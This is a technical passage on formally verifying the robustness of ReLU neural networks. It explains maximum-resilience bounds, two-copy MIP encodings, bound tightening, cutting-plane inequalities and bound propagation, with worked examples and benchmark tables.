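The maximum resilience Φ_m of a class m depends on a number α of at least 1 and a whole number k. It covers every input for which the network gives class m a probability at least α times that of every other class. Φ_m is the largest number such that perturbing any of these inputs by less than Φ_m in the L1 norm leaves fewer than k other classes with a probability equal to or above that of m. The bound for the whole network is the smallest Φ_m over all classes.

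In the two-sensor network from the first section, "continue" has the score max(0, x₁ − 10) + max(0, x₂ − 10) and "brake" always has the score 6. With α = 10, an input counts for "continue" if its score leads by at least ln 10, about 2.30. Each metre of total error changes the lead by at most one, so the weakest input that counts for "continue" tolerates 2.30 metres, which is the value of Φ. The same reasoning gives 2.30 metres for "brake". Many inputs tolerate far more. With both readings at 40 metres, the total error must reach 54 metres before the decision changes.

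With α = 1 and k = 1, the bound is zero for any class m that wins on some inputs and loses on others, because inputs at which m already ties with a rival count, and these need no perturbation for the rival to catch up. With k = 2, only a tie between three classes makes the bound zero. Any α above 1 rules out a zero bound, because the scores change continuously and losing a lead takes some perturbation.

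Cheng and colleagues used k = 2 in their experiments, so for perturbations below Φ_m, the bound guarantees only that m stays among the two highest-scoring classes. The network's decision could still change from "accelerate" to "change lane" within its reported resilience. Guaranteeing that the decision stays the same requires k = 1, for which the bound is never larger and may be much smaller.

The definition also does not use true labels. An input that the network confidently misclassifies counts like any other, so a network can have a high Φ_m and still make confident errors.

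### Two copies of the network in one program

In the one-input query, the original input is a constant. Here the solver chooses both the original input a and the perturbed input a + ε, so the program contains the network twice, with the same weights but separate variables for the neurons. Let sᵢ be the score of class i before the softmax. The program minimises e₁ + … + e_d subject to these constraints:

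- s_m(a) ≥ sᵢ(a) + ln α for every rival class i
- sᵢ(a + ε) ≥ s_m(a + ε) − M(1 − cᵢ) for every rival class i
- the cᵢ are 0 or 1 and add up to at least k
- eⱼ ≥ εⱼ and eⱼ ≥ −εⱼ for every input component j
- the ReLU constraints for both copies

The first line requires the original input to be confidently classified as m, using the logarithm rule from the previous section. The second and third lines require at least k other classes to score at least as high as m at the perturbed input. If cᵢ = 1, class i must meet this condition, and if cᵢ = 0, the large constant M makes the inequality hold automatically. The solver can select whichever k classes need the smallest perturbation. The fourth line expresses the L1 norm as in the one-input query, so the minimum is Φ_m. Fixing a to a single confident input gives a one-input problem whose answer is an upper limit on Φ_m. Cheng and colleagues start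 their search from such a solution.

The two-neuron network of the previous section shows how much harder the full program is. Within an L-infinity radius of 0.1 around the input (0.6, 0.2), both neurons were stable and a single linear program was enough. Over the whole input range, both are unstable, so two copies of the network need four binary variables, which have sixteen combinations. Letting the input vary over its whole range makes most ReLUs unstable, and the second copy doubles their number. If one copy has 70 unstable ReLUs, adding the second raises the number of combinations from about 10²¹ to about 10⁴².

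The relaxation also becomes looser. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and three ReLUs. When each input changes by up to 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.125 starting from the input (0, 0), and by at most 0.2 over all inputs. Relaxing the two copies separately gives a range from −2.85 to 1.5 for the change, because the relaxation loses the information that the two copies have nearly the same input. They therefore add a variable for the difference between the copies at every neuron. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so these variables stay small from layer to layer, and the range shrinks to ±0.275.

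This encoding, combined with further relaxation, produced safe overestimates of the largest change in an output value for networks of more than 5,000 neurons in five hours. Exact methods failed on networks of more than 64 neurons after a day. However, the largest change in an output value does not determine whether the class changes.

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) keep the program exact and look for neurons that behave alike in both copies of the network. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, every neuron that does not depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the copies can share one binary variable for it. These links, together with an attack that supplies good starting solutions, made their solver about 79 times faster than the plain two-copy program.

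### Results on two games

Cheng and colleagues computed Φ_m for networks that play two simulation games. In the first, an agent has nine sensors, each of which measures the distance to an apple, poison or a wall, so the network has 27 inputs. The second is DeepTraffic, a highway game in which the network takes a grid of the surrounding traffic as input and chooses actions such as changing lanes or braking.

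| Network | Class m | α | Φ_m | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 27 inputs, 15 neurons | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1537 | 0.4 |
| same | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3006 | 0.3 |
| same | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7666 | 0.1 |
| same | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2730 | 0.1 |
| same | 3 | 1.3 | 0.6904 | 1.5 |
| DeepTraffic, 30 inputs, 70 neurons | 0 | 4.022 | 11.3475 | 421.6 |
| same | 3 | 78.0305 | 69.9109 | 86.4 |
| DeepTraffic, 45 inputs, 70 neurons | 2 | 13.5258 | 7.6226 | 124.5 |
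| DeepTraffic, 60 inputs, 70 neurons | 2 | 2.2704 | 0.8089 | 2,246.8 |

For the agent, Φ grows about eightfold between α = 1.1 and α = 1.7. Much of this growth follows from the definition, because ln α, the lead that the other classes must overcome, grows more than fivefold.

The agent problems ran on 12 parallel threads and the DeepTraffic problems with 360-fold parallelism, so the last row represents up to 225 hours of processor time for one class of a network with 70 neurons. For comparison, when the same researchers checked single images against a fixed perturbation size on a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, seven of ten checks took 130 seconds or less on 12 threads.

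Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the larger problems sometimes needed a high α. Raising α makes the program easier by shrinking the set of inputs that count, but the guarantee then covers only that smaller set. A simpler program with one copy of the network finds the highest α that any input reaches. At α = 78, the guarantee is certain to cover an input only if the top probability exceeds 0.987, so it may not cover many of the close decisions that matter in traffic. The values of α also differ from class to class, so the results do not give the bound for a whole network, which requires every Φ_m at the same α.

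### Which inputs count as confident

As the previous section showed, Cheng and colleagues overstate the probability that α = 25 guarantees when there are ten classes. The mistake is mostly harmless, because including less confident inputs can only lower Φ_m. If the top class has a probability above τ, the other classes together have less than 1 − τ, so the top class is more than τ/(1 − τ) times as probable as any of them. Setting α = 19 therefore covers every input whose top class has a probability above 0.95, for any number of classes, and α = 25 covers those above about 0.96.

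*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold on the probability itself and bounds the softmax from both sides with piecewise linear functions. The gap between the true probability and the lower bound can reach one third with five classes and one half with ten, plus a small error that the user can set. With two classes, only the small error remains. A ratio between two probabilities has an exact encoding, so α is the better choice when there are many classes, provided the analyst converts it correctly.

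A more serious weakness is that Φ_m depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores of the two-sensor network by ten changes neither its decisions nor the tolerance of any single input. But inputs only 0.23 metres from a tie now count as confident at α = 10, so Φ falls from 2.30 to 0.23 metres. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the bound to compare networks objectively, but at a fixed α it can rank a network with less extreme probabilities above one that tolerates larger perturbations.

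Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead fix the perturbation and compute the smallest lead in score, δ, above which no input changes class. A lead of δ corresponds to α = e^δ, so for the same norm their result lies on the same curve as Φ_m with k = 1. They express δ as a percentage of the largest lead that any input of the class can reach, and rescaling the scores does not change this percentage. If both sensors in the example measure up to 50 metres, the largest lead for "continue" is 74. A total error of 3 metres can overturn leads of up to 3, or about 4% of the maximum, and after the rescaling these figures become 30 and 740. This form is also useful to an engineer who knows the sensor's error from a data sheet and wants to know which decisions to trust.

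### Units and inputs that no sensor would produce

Φ_m adds up changes to all the inputs, so its value depends on their units. If one input is a distance in metres and another a speed in kilometres per hour, an error of one metre adds as much to the sum as an error of one kilometre per hour. The value of 69.9 for DeepTraffic means little without the scale of the grid values, which Cheng and colleagues do not give. Dividing each eⱼ by the rated error of its sensor would make the terms comparable and keep the program linear. Athavale and colleagues instead give every input its own tolerance and treat categorical inputs separately.

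A harder problem is that the solver can choose any input in the permitted range, including images of pure noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that excluding meaningless inputs would require a formal description of meaningful ones, which generally does not exist. For a digit classifier with 550 neurons, they considered an attack that blackens a square of 9 by 9 pixels near the centre of the image. Across all permitted inputs, the attack could overturn leads of up to 36% of the maximum, on average over the pairs of classes. Among 70,000 images from the data set, the largest lead it overturned was 9%, and the most confident image of a class had a lead of 30%.

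The guarantee starts at a lead of 36%, so in this case it typically covers none of the real images, even though those with a lead between 9% and 30% all withstood the attack. A lead above 9% doesn't guarantee that the next image will withstand it. The guarantee does cover the more confident real images when the perturbation blackens 5 by 5 pixels in a corner, which overturns leads of only up to 9% of the maximum. Rotating the image by ten degrees, which hardly affects a person's ability to read it, overturns leads of up to about 80%.

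Realistic inputs are easier to describe for a network with a few physical sensors than for an image classifier. An engineer can often state which combinations of readings are possible, for instance that two sensors facing the same way never give distances more than a few metres apart. If such conditions are linear, they can be added directly to the program as constraints on a. They can raise Φ_m but never lower it, because they remove inputs from the search.

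### Confident reversals

Some systems have a fallback for unsure outputs, such as handing the decision to a person, so for them a perturbation that makes a confident decision unsure may be acceptable. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a symmetric form of global robustness, which fails only if two nearby inputs get different classes, both with a probability above the threshold. In the two-sensor network with α = 10, the total error must then remove a lead of 2.30 and produce an equal lead for the other class, which doubles the tolerated error to 4.61 metres. This weaker requirement is reasonable only if the fallback is safe, and a car at motorway speed may not have time to hand over.

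Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks pairs of nearby inputs through the network together instead of solving a MIP. At each layer it computes a safe bound on the difference between the two inputs in a pair, and it splits the set of pairs into smaller parts when the bound is too loose. It gives a yes-or-no result for a given perturbation and threshold, and does not compute the maximum.

Their largest example is a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor features, each scaled between −1 and 1. For changes of up to 0.01 in every feature, or 1/200 of the range, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.9 in 11 seconds. It could not settle the stricter, one-sided property within two hours. At a threshold of 0.6, it found two nearby inputs with different classes, both above the threshold. Another research group had trained the network with a penalty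 on large weights, which had already helped in other verification problems.

They compare TwoSafe only with their own 2024 method, which they describe as the state of the art and had tested on networks of up to 15 ReLUs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had by then computed bounds for an image classifier with 2,077 neurons. Computing these bounds took about five minutes on average for each pair of classes, for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel.

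High thresholds made the problem easier for TwoSafe too. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, with changes of up to 0.001, it proved the one-sided property in about three minutes at a threshold of 0.99 and in almost two hours at 0.7. At 0.6 it ran out of time. But if no input reaches the threshold, the property holds trivially and the proof is worthless. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs above the threshold and found them for every network except this one, so these proofs may cover no inputs. The one-copy program that Cheng and colleagues use to find the highest attainable α could show whether any input reaches the threshold.

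## Tightening the bounds before the search starts

The ReLU encoding is exact for any valid l and u, so tighter bounds leave the final answer unchanged but bring the relaxation closer to it. For an unstable neuron, the relaxation allows any output up to u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, this limit is 1 for bounds of −2 and 2, but 5,000 for bounds of −10,000 and 10,000. Cheng and colleagues used the constant M = 10,000 as their baseline. With bounds this loose, the relaxation rules out almost nothing, and the solver must rely almost entirely on splitting.

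In the two-neuron network from the previous sections, the relaxation could not certify even a radius of zero when the bounds covered all valid inputs. With bounds for a radius of 0.1, the problem needed no binary variables.

Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in the next. The range of a weighted sum can be as wide as the sum of its inputs' ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If each neuron's absolute weights add up to 3, a range of 0.2 per pixel can grow to 0.6 after one layer and to almost 49 after five. The true range is usually much narrower, because the effects of different neurons partly cancel. But a wide computed range tends to include zero, so the solver must treat the neuron as unstable, and the neuron's triangle then passes more false outputs to later layers.

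### Ways to compute l and u

Interval arithmetic requires the least computation of the methods, with only one pass through the network. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. The method treats all inputs to a neuron as independent, which is correct in the first layer, where each pixel or sensor reading can vary on its own. Tjeng and colleagues use only interval arithmetic in that layer because no method could give better bounds there. In later layers, the inputs are neurons that depend on the same pixels, and interval arithmetic may combine the highest value of one with the lowest value of another even though no image produces both.

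Linear programming takes these dependencies into account. *DCEmbed* (2026) describes the procedure, called optimisation-based bound tightening. The procedure goes through the layers in order and, for each neuron, minimises and maximises the weighted sum subject to the constraints of all earlier layers, using the bounds already found for those layers. The binary variables are usually relaxed, so each bound requires solving one linear program. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that solving two linear programs per neuron takes a lot of computation in deep and large networks, and that the benefit also depends on how good the initial intervals are.

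Keeping the binary variables in these subproblems gives the best possible bounds, but each subproblem may then take exponential time. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that with hundreds of unstable neurons, the resulting bounds are generally inaccurate even with a solver as strong as Gurobi. As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues solve a small MIP for each neuron, covering only a fixed number of preceding layers, such as two, and taking the ranges at the start of that window as given. The MIPs for neurons in the same layer are independent, so they can run in parallel.

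These small MIPs can give correct bounds even if the solver stops early. Tjeng and colleagues rightly disagreed with Cheng and colleagues, who had warned that the solver must finish. As in any branch-and-bound search, stopping early leaves a proven limit that is valid, though it may be loose. The largest z found so far is not a safe bound, because a larger one may exist.

Tjeng and colleagues combine fast and slow methods in a scheme they call progressive bounds tightening. For each neuron, they start with interval arithmetic. If this shows that the neuron is stable, they stop, because tighter bounds could not improve the encoding. They use linear programming only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. For these, they compute the upper bound first and skip the linear program for the lower bound if the upper bound determines the sign. For max-pooling, they likewise stop refining an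 input's bounds once those bounds rule it out as the maximum.

### The radius each method certifies

In the two-neuron network, the margin is g = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the original input is (0.6, 0.2). Suppose each input can change by up to r, with r between 0.1 and 0.2. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 2r and 0.4 + 2r, so h₁ is always on. x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between l = −0.2 − 2r and u = −0.2 + 2r, so h₂ is unstable.

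Interval arithmetic combines the smallest h₁, which is 0.4 − 2r, with the largest h₂, which is 2r − 0.2. The margin is therefore at least

(0.4 − 2r) − 2(2r − 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.7 − 6r,

which is positive for r below 0.7/6, or about 0.117. The bound is pessimistic because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is at its lower limit, whereas h₂ is largest when x₁ is at its upper limit.

The linear relaxation uses the same l and u but only one value of x₁. The upper edge of the triangle for h₂ has the slope u/(u − l), which is less than one half. Lowering x₁ therefore reduces h₁ by more than it reduces the relaxed value of 2h₂, so the margin falls. Raising x₂ lowers h₁ and raises the relaxed h₂, so the margin falls again. The worst input is thus x₁ = 0.6 − r and x₂ = 0.2 + r. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is then −0.2, halfway between l and u, and the relaxation allows h₂ to be half of u, or r − 0.1. This gives

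(0.4 − 2r) − 2(r − 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.5 − 4r,

which is positive for r below 0.125.

In the real network, h₂ is 0 at this input because the sum is negative. The true margin there is 0.3 − 2r, which reaches zero at r = 0.15, the minimum adversarial distortion found earlier. At a radius of 0.12, interval arithmetic raises a false alarm, but the relaxation gives a certificate. At 0.14, both raise a false alarm, and the solver must split on h₂.

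### How much tightening saves

Tjeng and colleagues measured the value of each part of their method in an ablation, removing one part at a time. The task was to find the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs for an L-infinity radius of 0.1. Times are average seconds per image, and the last column counts the subproblems the solver explored.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total | Subproblems |
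|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 |
| Bounds for all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
| Symmetric bounds, −M and M | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 |

With the full method, the solver spends almost all its time computing bounds and hardly needs to search. It solved the problem without branching for more than 95% of the images. Starting with interval arithmetic halves the time spent on bounds without weakening the formulation.

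In the third version, the bounds hold for every valid image, not only those within the radius, so more neurons are unstable and the search takes about 700 times as long. The total of 57.96 seconds excludes the 3,593 seconds needed to compute the bounds, which is done once for all images. Over a test set of 10,000 images, this adds only about 0.4 seconds per image, but checking a single image would take about an hour.

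The last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Cheng and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues, and Lomuscio and Maganti used symmetric bounds like these. Computing bounds took 97% of the total of 4,598 seconds. A likely reason is that the linear programs for later layers use the relaxation of earlier layers, which symmetric bounds loosen. The search also became more than 1,600 times slower, and 3% of the cases timed out.

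Tjeng and colleagues conclude that their verifier should be several orders of magnitude faster than these earlier ones. They inferred this from the ablation because none of the earlier groups had published code. The network also suited the method, because its training had minimised a provable error bound and left few neurons unstable. On an ordinary network, the search would have to resolve more unstable neurons, even with good bounds.

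Cheng and colleagues found more mixed results. They tested whether a perturbation of a given size could change the result for one image of a digit, and compared three versions: M = 10,000 for every neuron, constants from interval arithmetic, and constants from the small MIPs. The third version also made the solver split on neurons in early layers first. Each run used 12 threads and had a one-hour limit.

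In the MNIST results, the small MIPs usually saved time when no harmful change existed and the solver had to prove its absence. Of the twelve queries that ended in a proof, they were fastest in ten, and in five of those twelve no other version finished within the hour. In all six queries that ended in a harmful input, they were slower than interval arithmetic. For example, on one query with no harmful change, on a network with 200 hidden neurons, the small MIPs took 65.5 seconds while the first two versions timed out. On another query on the same network, where a harmful change did exist, the small MIPs took 3,198 seconds and interval arithmetic took 261.

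A proof has to exclude every case, so it benefits from a tight relaxation everywhere. A search for a harmful input can stop at the first one, and in three of the six queries the solver found one within about a second, before the small MIPs could have finished. Preprocessing can account for at most about a minute of the increase from 261 to 3,198 seconds, since other queries on this network finished in about that time with preprocessing included. The rest must come from the search, where the changed splitting order may have led the solver away from the solution. Running an attack first, and tightening bounds only if it fails, avoids most of this extra time.

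Interval arithmetic alone often did not help. It was slower than setting M = 10,000 on four of the six queries for which one of these two versions needed between 100 seconds and an hour. The ablation by Tjeng and colleagues suggests why, noting that none of the earlier MILP verifiers restricted its bounds to images around the given one. Intervals that hold for every possible image are too wide to help much.

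### Inequalities for the individual inputs of a neuron

Even with perfect values of l and u, the standard encoding ignores the individual inputs of a neuron. Inequalities such as h₂ ≤ x₂, from the earlier example, make up for this, and Anderson and colleagues found the complete set of them. Let the neuron have inputs xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, weights wᵢ, a bias b and the binary variable a. If all the weights are positive, every subset I of the inputs gives the inequality

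y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ wᵢUᵢ)·a,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the others. For an input with a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ swap places.

If a = 1, the inequality limits y to the weighted sum with some inputs replaced by their upper bounds, which never excludes the correct value of y. If a = 0, no term on the right-hand side is negative, so y = 0 is still allowed. If I contains every input, the inequality is the standard one with l, and if I is empty, it is the standard one with u. A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, and the standard encoding includes two of them. Including all of them gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron.

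The solver adds inequalities from this family only as it needs them, and their form lets it find them quickly. Each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side, depending on whether it belongs to I. Choosing the smaller term for each input at the current relaxed solution gives the strictest inequality of the family at that point. If the relaxed solution satisfies this inequality, it satisfies all the others.

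One such inequality, for h₂ and the subset containing only x₁, is enough for the two-neuron example. At the input where the linear relaxation went wrong, x₁ is at its lower limit of 0.6 − r, and the inequality becomes h₂ ≤ −0.2a. Since neither h₂ nor a can be negative, both must be 0, as in the real network. The relaxation now certifies every radius below 0.15, the exact value, and the solver never has to split.

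| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.7 − 6r | 0.117 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 − 4r | 0.125 |
| Linear relaxation with one added inequality | 0.3 − 2r | 0.150 |
| Exact | 0.3 − 2r | 0.150 |

This works so well because the network has only one unstable neuron at these radii. Anderson and colleagues tested the inequalities on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, using 100 images, a radius of 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes. With the standard encoding, Gurobi failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems, and the average time was 1,233 seconds (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme times). Adding the inequalities cut the average to 174 seconds. On a second network of the same shape, trained with a penalty on the size of its weights, the average fell from 435 to 9 seconds.

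An older formulation is just as tight for a single neuron and needs few inequalities, but it gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs. It took an average of 890 seconds on the first network and 1,120 on the second, where even the standard encoding was faster. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the standard encoding as the most popular in work that embeds ReLU networks in optimisation problems.

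Inequalities that each involve only one neuron cannot always prevent false alarms. In the one-input example from the first section, with h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x), the triangle is already the tightest relaxation of each neuron, yet together the triangles allow h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Adding the inequality 2h₁ ≤ h₂, which involves both neurons, excludes this point and removes the false alarm.

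Computing such joint inequalities for a whole network takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them only for a small set of neurons, chosen by the rules verifiers normally use to decide where to split. They added this method to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. On fully connected digit classifiers, the modified version solved 49% more queries than the original and took 17% less time.

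### Leaving out binary variables

Bounds that show a neuron is stable remove its binary variable. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) remove binary variables from some neurons that remain unstable. They write the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2. In a minimisation, an absolute value with a positive coefficient is known to need no binary variable, because making it larger than necessary cannot lower the objective.

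In the two-neuron example, the verifier minimises the margin g = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1. At a radius of 0.25 both neurons are unstable, so the standard encoding has two binary variables. But h₁ needs only the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, because its coefficient is positive. These constraints allow h₁ to exceed its true value, but any excess would raise the margin, so h₁ equals max(0, x₁ − x₂) at the minimum. The other neuron, h₂, still needs a binary variable because its coefficient is negative. Without one, the minimisation would push h₂ above its true value, and the computed margin would be too low. Removing the binary variable for h₁ reduces the number of cases from four to two.

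The same shortcut works when the solver looks for the smallest harmful change. The margin then appears in the constraint h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0.1, which only becomes harder to satisfy if h₁ is too large.

To find an upper bound on the same quantity, the solver maximises it. This swaps the roles of positive and negative coefficients, so h₁ needs a binary variable and h₂ does not. When a verifier computes both bounds for a neuron, each unstable neuron in the preceding layer therefore needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems, whereas the standard encoding uses one in both. This is the 50% reduction that Xu and colleagues report. If only the lower bound of the margin matters, the reduction depends on how many coefficients are positive.

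The rule does not apply directly to neurons further back, because their outputs enter other ReLUs, some of which raise the margin and some of which lower it. Too large an output may therefore lower the margin. Xu and colleagues state a theorem that no complete method can use fewer binary variables than SART unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

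This is too strong as a statement about every network. If all weights after the first hidden layer and all coefficients of the margin are positive, a larger output from any neuron can only raise the margin, so the minimisation needs no binary variables in any layer. P ≠ NP also cannot establish the exact number of binary variables required, since an encoding with a tenth fewer could still take exponential time. The theorem is more convincing as a limit on what the sign rule itself can achieve in a general network.

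### SART layer by layer

Xu and colleagues apply the sign rule to each layer in turn in a verifier called LayerABS, because saving binary variables in one layer out of ten would not help much. To compute the bounds of a neuron in the middle of the network, LayerABS treats that neuron as the output and exactly encodes only the last few layers before it, usually two. The sign rule then reduces the number of binary variables in the layer directly before the neuron. The resulting MIPs resemble the small ones of Cheng and colleagues but have fewer binary variables. The tighter bounds determine the sign of more neurons in the next layer, so that layer needs fewer binary variables too.

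LayerABS first uses only linear bounds and no binary variables. If these do not decide the case, it encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps the linear bounds for the others. It encodes the entire network exactly only if this also fails.

Xu and colleagues compared LayerABS with three complete verifiers: MIPVerify (the tool of Tjeng and colleagues), Marabou, and β-CROWN (the branch-and-bound method behind the winner of the annual competition). They used 100 images of digits for each of six fully connected networks, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The table shows how many images each tool timed out on.

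| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | LayerABS | MIPVerify | Marabou | β-CROWN on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 13 | 20 | 48 | 53 |
| 5 × 80 | 17 | 30 | 54 | 51 |
| 6 × 100 | 17 | 34 | 58 | 49 |
| 9 × 100 | 16 | 33 | 69 | 55 |
| 10 × 80 | 10 | 23 | 55 | 42 |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 47 | 60 | 41 |

The largest of these networks has 1,800 hidden neurons, which is small for a comparison with β-CROWN, because β-CROWN's strength is computing bounds quickly on large networks. In these runs β-CROWN returned no harmful input for any image, although LayerABS found twelve on the smallest network. Running an attack before the search might have prevented some of β-CROWN's timeouts. The comparison with MIPVerify is more informative because both tools solve MILPs, and LayerABS had 35% to 57% fewer timeouts.

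Little of that advantage comes from the new encoding. When Xu and colleagues changed only the encoding in LayerABS back to the standard one, timeouts on the largest network rose from 25 to 26, compared with 47 for MIPVerify. SART cut the average time by 3% to 9% across the six networks, and by 7% to 27% on the images that needed a MILP and finished in time. Most of the improvement over MIPVerify must therefore come from the staged use of linear bounds and partial encodings. On the largest network, the first stage settled 38 images and the second settled 37. The other 25 timed out in the second stage, so LayerABS never encoded the whole network.

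The encoding matters more when the solver works without linear bounds. Xu and colleagues tested seven hard cases on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, with the time limit raised to 20,000 seconds. SART took 21% to 61% less time than the standard encoding on all seven. In one case it took 5,865 seconds, compared with 15,168 for the standard encoding. However, both encodings, as written in the paper, use a single constant M for each neuron, the variant that was much slower in the ablation by Tjeng and colleagues. Xu and colleagues do not report how much time SART would save compared with an encoding that uses separate values of l and u.

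## Searching the cases: general solvers and specialised verifiers

Even with good bounds, some neurons usually stay unstable. If the relaxation is then too loose to settle the query, the solver has to split the problem into cases. In the two-neuron network at a radius of 0.13, the linear relaxation shows only that the margin is at least 0.5 − 4r = −0.02, which does not rule out a harmful change. Only h₂ is unstable at this radius, so the solver splits on it. With h₂ off, the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.04. With h₂ on, it is 1.9 − x₁ − 3x₂, which is at least 0.18. Both bounds are positive, so the solver needs no further splits and certifies the radius after three relaxations. The lower of the two bounds, 0.04, holds for the whole problem.

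At a radius of 0.16, the relaxation gives a margin of −0.14 at the input (0.44, 0.36). The actual network gives a margin of −0.02 at that input, so the input is truly harmful and the search ends before the first split.

### Which neuron to split first

When the solver looked for the smallest harmful L-infinity change in the two-neuron network over all valid inputs, it split on h₂ first and needed three relaxations. If it had split on h₁ first, it would have needed five. The case with h₁ off would get a lower bound of 0.2, but with h₁ on, the relaxation of h₂ would be as loose as before and the bound would stay at zero, so the solver would still have to split that case on h₂. In a large network, an unhelpful split near the top of the tree can duplicate almost all the work below it.

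Cheng and colleagues set the solver to split on neurons in early layers first. A neuron in the first hidden layer depends only on the input, and its state influences every later layer, so fixing that state tends to narrow the ranges of many other neurons. They timed this rule only in combination with their small MIPs for tightening bounds, so their results don't isolate its effect.

Newer rules estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound. A common one, filtered smart branching, ranks the unstable neurons by a quickly computed score, then computes actual bounds for the best few. *E-Globe* adds a bonus for splits that agree with the on-off pattern at the best attack found so far, because the true minimum often lies near that attack. On the single instance tested, the lower bound rose faster with the bonus than with the ordinary rule, though the difference became clear only after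 about 200 rounds of splitting.

### Starting solutions and parallel threads

Knowing a harmful change from the start lets the solver discard more cases and makes the problem smaller. If an attack on the two-neuron network has found a harmful change of 0.16, the search only has to cover inputs within 0.16 of the original. Within that range, h₁ is always on, so one of the two binary variables can be removed.

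To compute the maximum resilience Φ_m, Cheng and colleagues first solve two small MIPs. One finds a confidently classified input, and the other finds the smallest harmful change to that input, of size Φ_ini. They use this change as the starting solution. They also require the sum of the changes, ε₁ + … + ε_d, to lie between −Φ_ini and Φ_ini. This constraint is weaker than necessary because positive and negative changes cancel. Requiring e₁ + … + e_d ≤ Φ_ini, where the eⱼ are the absolute changes, would also be linear and would exclude more candidate changes. They do not compare solving times with and without the starting solution.

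Separate cases hardly depend on one another, so several processor threads can work on them at once. Cheng and colleagues compared 8, 16, 24, 32 and 64 threads on a digit network with 200 hidden neurons and a perturbation of 0.01. Adding threads made the solver much faster up to 32 threads, but hardly any faster after that. With 400 hidden neurons, or when computing the maximum resilience, the solver kept getting faster at higher thread counts. They suspect that extra threads do not help with problems below a certain difficulty. This is plausible, since a search with only a few open cases leaves most threads idle.

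### Bound propagation in place of linear programs

Solving a linear program for every subproblem limits the speed of a general MIP solver. In the ablation by Tjeng and colleagues, the version with bounds for all valid images explored about 12 subproblems per second. On the ACAS Xu networks, the specialised verifier α,β-CROWN explored 7.15 million subproblems in 281 seconds, or about 25,000 per second, according to *Clip-and-Verify*. The networks and hardware differ, so these figures show only roughly how large the gap is.

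Specialised verifiers achieve this speed by bounding each case with linear functions. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, its output y satisfies

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the ReLU.

The basic method, CROWN, starts from the margin and works backwards through the network. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. At the end, the margin has a lower bound of the form a·x + c, which depends only on the input. Within an L-infinity radius r around x₀, the minimum of this function is

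a·x₀ + c − r(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

For the L1 norm, the largest |aⱼ| replaces the sum. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can run for thousands of cases at once.

The one-input network from the first section shows what the slopes do. It has h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x), with x between −2 and 2, and the margin h₂ − h₁ is never negative. The upper line for h₁ is 0.5x + 1 and the lower line for h₂ is 2αx, so the margin is at least

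(2α − 0.5)x − 1.

The minimum of this bound is −4 with α = 1, −2 with α = 0, and −1 with α = 0.25. The linear program over the triangles also gives −1, so in this example the right slope makes the linear program unnecessary. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. α-CROWN tunes the slopes for the ranges of the hidden neurons as well as for the margin.

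A bound of −1 still does not settle the query, so the verifier splits on h₁. Setting α = 0 settles the case x ≤ 0. In the other case, the margin is at least 2αx − x, which equals x when α = 1. But the formula for the minimum returns −2, because it covers the whole range from −2 to 2 and ignores the condition x ≥ 0 that defines the case.

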